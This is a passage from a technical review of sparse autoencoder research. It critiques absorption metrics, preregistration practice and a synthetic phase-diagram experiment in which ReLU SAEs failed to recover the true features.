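Zhang and colleagues then replaced the score with the parent–child decoder gap, which compares the SAE's decoder directions with a family's parent and child directions. They developed this measure on one set of families and froze it before they scored a separate, held-out set. The correlations, which control for family size, were:

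| | Families used for development | Held-out families |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | −0.681 | −0.605 |
| Layer 11 | −0.933 | −0.914 |

Zhang and colleagues estimated the parent direction differently in the two layers, choosing each estimate on the development families. The held-out families guard against a lucky choice, and the correlations were only slightly weaker on them. The researchers also repeated the analysis with randomly assembled families, which rarely produced correlations as strong as the real ones (p = 0.002 on the held-out set), so an arbitrary grouping of words does not explain the result. They acknowledge that word frequency and similar spellings still might explain it.

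The correlations show that families are ordered as predicted, but they do not show a jump. The SAEs all had the same sparsity setting, so nothing comparable to λ varied. The ordering could also arise without a threshold. After controlling for family size, the predicted penalty depends almost entirely on α. A child direction has a cosine similarity with its parent of 0.97 when α is 0.25, 0.89 when it is 0.5 and 0.71 when it is 1. Even an SAE with a perfect latent for every child would therefore have decoder directions closer to the parent when α is small. Random families might not reveal this, because their members may all be about equally unrelated.

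Zhang and colleagues also changed the model's activations directly. Adding a family's parent direction at layer 6 made the model favour the parent category slightly more, and reversing the direction had the opposite effect. Random directions did almost nothing. But adding a child direction had the same median effect as adding the parent direction (+0.0523). The experiment therefore shows that the family's general region matters, but not that the SAE has a separate parent latent.

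A further control would repeat the analysis with an SAE that has random decoder directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with parts fixed at, or kept close to, their random starting values. These SAEs scored nearly as well as ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72). If the decoder gap were equally strong with random directions, it would not be evidence of what the SAE had learned.

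### Fixing the metric before the sweep

Preregistration prevented Zhang and colleagues from presenting the second measure as the original plan, but it could not make the first measure valid. A simulation in which every child had its own latent would have exposed the 1/K baseline before they measured any real family. Researchers planning a sweep can likewise run their metric on artificial results with no transition and check that it doesn't show one.

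They can also specify when a metric is too unreliable to use. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) studied small language models that learn a grammatical rule and later lose it. Their plan left a prediction unscored if the metric failed a basic check or an intervention damaged unrelated abilities. They discarded one result for the second reason even though it matched their prediction. A similar rule in HiPACE could have required the score to be independent of family size when there is no absorption. Researchers must set such rules in advance, or they could use them to excuse any unwelcome result.

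A valid measure can also contradict the prediction. In *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, Richards (2026) tested whether a measure of local twisting in Gemma 2 2B's activation space is larger along the directions of active latents. The measure was about 25% smaller there than in the matched controls, and Richards kept the preregistered verdict that the prediction was false. Another comparison lacked suitable matches, so Richards reported it as "undefined".

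Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, recommends fixing the main outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule in advance, and disclosing any pilot work. This matters because design choices can change the result. Across 2,430 versions of an experiment on how strongly an initial number biases a language model's estimates, Vaccaro found strongly positive bias in some, none in others and strongly negative bias in others. Researchers have similar freedom when designing an SAE sweep. The two-sweep approach described earlier follows Vaccaro's advice if the researcher discloses the first sweep as a pilot and preregisters the second.

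## A synthetic test grid: the predicted phases did not appear

Zhang and colleagues' formula compares the losses of possible dictionaries, but training is not guaranteed to find the one with the lowest loss. In the survey *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) asks more broadly when the lowest-loss dictionaries all contain the true feature directions and when they merge features that occur together. Problem O43 in Levine's MAIS agenda, a companion collection of open problems, specifies an experiment that would map when each outcome occurs in trained SAEs.

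In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) reported 200 runs that follow the specification and 3,300 more with a faster optimiser. No SAE recovered all the features, and none merged any two features.

### Recovery, merging and splitting

The artificial data have 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions. Each feature appears in one in 32 inputs, with a strength between 1 and 2, so an average input contains eight features. The features form 128 pairs, and the nesting fraction is the share of pairs in which the second feature (the child) can appear only when the first (the parent) does.

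The SAEs use ReLU and an L1 penalty. The grid has eleven nesting fractions from 0 to 1, five values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.01, and dictionaries of 128, 256 and 512 latents. That makes 165 cells, each with 20 seeds.

An SAE recovers the dictionary if each of the 256 features has its own latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 between them. A feature is split if two latents have a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with it. A latent merges two features if it is within a distance of 0.05 of some combination of their directions and has a cosine similarity of at most 0.90 with each.

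The merge test is much stricter than the recovery test. A latent with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to a feature differs from its closest multiple of that feature by 0.31, six times the merge test's limit. Even a latent with a cosine similarity of 0.99 to a perfect blend of two features would fail the merge test, with a difference of 0.14. The lack of merges is therefore weaker evidence than the lack of recoveries. A looser test would need a baseline for chance matches, since 256 features form 32,640 pairs.

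### Good reconstruction from the wrong directions

Plascencia preregistered the implementation and ran ten of the 165 cells exactly as specified, with each update computed from all 262,144 training inputs. Reconstruction was almost perfect, with an average loss from reconstruction error between 0.0000027 and 0.0056, compared with roughly 5 to 9 for an SAE that outputs nothing.

The directions were mostly wrong. The table shows the six cells in which half of the pairs were nested and each input contained about six features. The last column is the paper's reported density multiplied by dictionary size.

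| Latents | λ | Matched features | Features with a latent at 0.90 or above | Median best cosine | Latents active per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.0001 | 0.0% | 2.2 | 0.47 | 80 |
| 256 | 0.0003 | 0.1% | 9.6 | 0.51 | 75 |
| 256 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 15.4 | 0.57 | 78 |
| 256 | 0.003 | 0.5% | 23.1 | 0.73 | 115 |
| 256 | 0.01 | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.58 | 122 |
| 512 | 0.001 | 3.6% | 34.3 | 0.71 | 120 |

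The median best cosine is the similarity between a typical feature and its closest latent. Random directions would score about 0.34 with 256 latents and 0.37 with 512. The SAEs scored higher, so they learned something about the features, but far less than recovery requires.

The best of the five penalties was λ = 0.003. At 0.01, the median best cosine fell from 0.73 to 0.58, and the number of features with a latent at 0.90 or above fell from 23 to zero. The lower median alone does not explain the drop to zero, because the median was about the same at 0.001, where 15 features had such a latent. The penalties were spaced about a factor of three apart, so we cannot tell whether the close matches disappeared suddenly.

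The grid may also stop at too low a penalty. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* reports that in a smaller toy model, with 22 well-represented features in 8 dimensions, L1 SAEs recovered 23% of the features at λ = 0.01 and 77% at 0.1. O43 halves the squared error in its loss, so its highest penalty corresponds to only 0.02 on that scale. Feature strengths also differ, so the comparison is rough, but higher penalties would be worth testing.

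Doubling the dictionary at λ = 0.001 raised the matched share from 0.1% to 3.6%, or about nine features out of 256. Plascencia calls dictionary size the strongest lever, which is true for the matched share, but the median cosine varied more across penalties (0.47 to 0.73) than with doubling (0.57 to 0.71).

### What zero out of 20 can rule out

If each run succeeds with probability *p*, then *n* runs all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that the failures leave plausible:

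p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For the 20 runs in one cell, this bound is 13.9%. A setting that recovered the whole dictionary in one run out of ten would still produce no recoveries in 12% of 20-run experiments. Getting the bound below 1% would take 299 runs per cell.

Pooling all 200 runs lowers the bound to 1.5%, but only for the average across the ten cells. If recovery were possible in just one cell, the success rate there could still be as high as 13.9%. The cells differ in λ, nesting and dictionary size, so there is no reason to expect them all to have the same rate.

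The bounds also cover only variation from the SAE's starting weights, because the seed changes nothing else. All the runs share the same 256 feature directions, and runs with the same nesting fraction share their training inputs. The results could differ for another set of directions.

### All 256 features at once

Full recovery is an all-or-nothing score, like exact match for language models. If an SAE finds each feature with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it finds all 256 with probability 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 8%. There would then be a 20% chance that all 20 runs fail, even though each SAE found nearly every feature. At 99.9% per feature, the chance of full recovery is 77%. A map of full recovery could therefore show a sharp boundary where the chance of finding each feature rose by less than one percentage point. The boundary would also get sharper with more features, which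 could be mistaken for a phase transition.

These figures depend on independence. If an SAE always missed the same two rare features, it could find over 99% of the features and still never recover all of them.

The share of matched features avoids this problem because it counts each match. In O43, SAEs matched 215 of 51,200 possible features (0.42%) across the 200 runs, and about 185 of those matches came from the single cell with 512 latents. No SAE was just short of full recovery, which is much stronger evidence of the failure than either bound.

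The matched share still depends on a cutoff of 0.95, and in the table it barely changes while the median cosine rises from 0.47 to 0.73. A graded score is better for locating a change. *SynthSAEBench* uses the average cosine similarity over one-to-one matches, as Song and colleagues did.

All of these scores describe only the decoder. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* checked whether matched latents activate when their features are present. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of 22 features had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 that never activated when the feature was present. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of 22 did. So even with a high matched share, the encoder would still need to be checked.

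### Counting activations above 10⁻⁸

Plascencia reports that the learned codes are 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones, where a latent counts as active if its value exceeds 10⁻⁸. The features have strengths between 1 and 2, so even a latent at a millionth of that strength counts as active.

Such a cutoff can greatly change how many latents count as active. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) trained a dictionary of 16,896 latents on GPT-2 with a method that adjusts the activations separately for each input. None of the activations was exactly zero, but only about 19 per input were above 10⁻⁵. ReLU does produce exact zeros, so the effect should be smaller in O43, though an L1 penalty can leave many weak activations. Between λ = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, activations shrank, but the number of active latents rose from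 78 to 122, even though a sparsity penalty is meant to reduce it.

Some of the extra density must be real. If a feature's closest latent has a cosine similarity of 0.58, that latent can account for only a third of the feature's squared length, so near-perfect reconstruction needs several more latents. Recounting the active latents in the published checkpoints with cutoffs of 10⁻⁴, 0.01 and 0.1 would show how much of the density remains at each cutoff, without new training.

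The lowest ratio also depends on the choice of unit. The 512-latent SAEs are 9.9 times denser when measured by the share of latents that are active. When measured by count, they have 120 active latents for six features, a ratio of 20. Neither the unit nor the cutoff affects the cosine similarities, so the SAEs failed to recover the features whichever unit or cutoff is used.

### Longer training and a faster optimiser

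An SAE that had not finished training could also have the wrong directions. To check, Plascencia continued the 20 runs at the best penalty, λ = 0.003, from 200,000 updates to 400,000. The median best cosine went from 0.727 to 0.729, and about 23 features still had a latent with a cosine of 0.90 or above.

The same cell was then retrained with small random batches of 4,096 inputs, the usual way to train an SAE. The median reached 0.739 after about 60,000 steps and stayed there. This took under ten minutes instead of ten hours, which made it practical to run all 165 cells.

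Those 3,300 runs also produced no recoveries or merges. Recovery was possible in only 2,200 of them, because 128 latents cannot match 256 features. The highest matched share in any cell was 4.6%, with 512 latents, λ = 0.001 and no nesting.

These checks make undertraining an unlikely explanation at λ = 0.003, but Plascencia did not extend training in the 512-latent cell, where most of the matches occurred. Over the last 4,000 updates of the original runs, the loss typically changed by 0.07%, but in one run it changed by 1.5%, which is a lot for the final 2% of training. Both optimisers also used the same learning rate and starting weights, so the checks provide little evidence about other learning rates or starting weights.

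### Nesting also makes features rarer

The matched share hardly depended on nesting. In the small-batch grid, it peaked at 4.6% with no nested pairs and at 4.5% when every pair was nested. But the experiment cannot isolate the effect of nesting, because nesting also makes the child features rarer. A child appears only if its parent is present and its own one-in-32 draw succeeds, so its frequency drops from one input in 32 to one in 1,024. That leaves about 256 examples in the training data instead of 8,192.

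Nesting every pair also reduces the average number of features present in an input from 8 to 4.1. Fewer features mean less interference, which should help recovery, but rarer features are harder to learn. These two effects could cancel each other and any effect of nesting itself.

At λ = 0.01, the median best cosine stayed between 0.58 and 0.59 up to a nesting fraction of 0.5, then fell to 0.54 at 0.8 and 0.47 at 1. The rarity of child features alone could explain this drop. Children make up half of all features when every pair is nested, so if SAEs learn rare features badly, the median falls as the children's share approaches 50%. Separate medians for parents and children would show whether this is the cause.

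The ratio of reported to true density has a similar problem. It rises from 15 to 28 as nesting increases, but only because the true density halves. The reported density, which is the share of active latents, falls slightly from 0.479 to 0.450.

*SynthSAEBench* corrects for rarity by dividing a child's sampling probability by its parent's. That wouldn't work here, because both probabilities are 1/32, so the child would appear every time its parent did. A better control would keep the second feature in each pair at one input in 1,024 but let it appear independently of the first. This would match the nested data in both rarity and the average number of features. Plascencia lists a matched-frequency control as a next step.

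### The lowest loss and the trained dictionary

The MAIS agenda includes a proof that merging is optimal for two nested features. The best dictionary has one latent for the parent and one for the combined direction of parent and child. The O43 runs do not contradict this, because they use 256 features and a different loss.

The proof also assumes ideal activations. An SAE computes its activations in one step, and the accuracy it loses by doing so is called its amortisation gap. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), this gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to find an optimal sparse code for every input. O'Neill and colleagues prove that a one-step encoder cannot do this for all sparse inputs, even when compressed sensing could recover them.

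The O43 data seem to be such a case. By the sparse-recovery boundary described earlier, L1 minimisation given the true directions should succeed with up to about 17 features present, and on average at most eight are present. A one-step encoder that reads each feature along its own direction gets interference with a standard deviation of about 0.54. If it ignores readings below 1, it should activate about six correct latents and eight wrong ones, by a rough normal approximation.

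A dictionary that ignores the features can have a lower loss than one that contains them. For example, 128 latents that point both ways along each of the 64 axes reconstruct every input perfectly, with a total activity of about 27, compared with 12 for the true features. At λ = 0.01, the extra activity adds 0.15 to the loss. The true features therefore give a lower loss only if the encoder's errors add less than this, which is 1.6% of the loss of an SAE that outputs nothing (9.3). That is unlikely with more wrong latents than right ones, and the margin is even smaller at lower penalties. The SAEs may have failed to recover the features because doing so would not have lowered the loss, rather than because training got stuck.

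*SynthSAEBench* tested SAEs with a more powerful encoder that selects latents one at a time. They reconstructed the data better than other designs but recovered the features less well, so closing the amortisation gap may not be enough.

Korznikov and colleagues trained several SAE designs on 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. On average, 20 features were present, and L0 was set to 20. TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, despite having a one-step encoder. BatchTopK SAEs found only three features with a cosine similarity above 0.8, even though they could not use dense codes either. O43 covers only ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, so its result may not apply to TopK.

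*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives conditions under which a dictionary whose loss is within a constant factor of the optimum still recovers true directions. The theory assumes that fewer latents are active than the activation vector has dimensions. By the 10⁻⁸ count, the O43 SAEs had at least 75 active latents in 64 dimensions, so the theory doesn't cover them as measured.

A researcher could distinguish a bad optimum from bad training by starting an SAE at the true dictionary. They would first fix the decoder, train only the encoder, and compare the loss with that of the SAEs in O43. If the new loss is lower, training missed a better solution. If it is higher, they would then train the decoder too and check whether the latents drift away from the features.

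### What makes it a "phase"

Plascencia uses "diffuse phase" for a combination of three observations: almost no reconstruction error, a matched share below 4%, and codes about ten or more times denser than the true ones. All 20 seeds in each cell reached this combination, with final losses that agreed to three decimal places, so it is not a mixture of good and bad runs. But the paper's conclusion that every latent stays away from every true feature is too strong, because 44 of the 200 runs contained at least one match.

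In physics, a phase needs a boundary, but the O43 grid has no region of recovery or merging, so it has no boundary to test. The grid also has only one system size, because going from 256 to 512 latents changes the ratio of latents to features. The higher matched share in the larger dictionary could be part of a gradual improvement.

A researcher could look for a boundary by reducing the number of features in each input from eight toward one, with enough training inputs to compensate, until the matched share starts to rise. Repeating the sweep with twice as many dimensions, features, latents and features per input would then show whether the rise gets sharper. The full small-batch grid took only 29.5 GPU-hours, so such a test is feasible.
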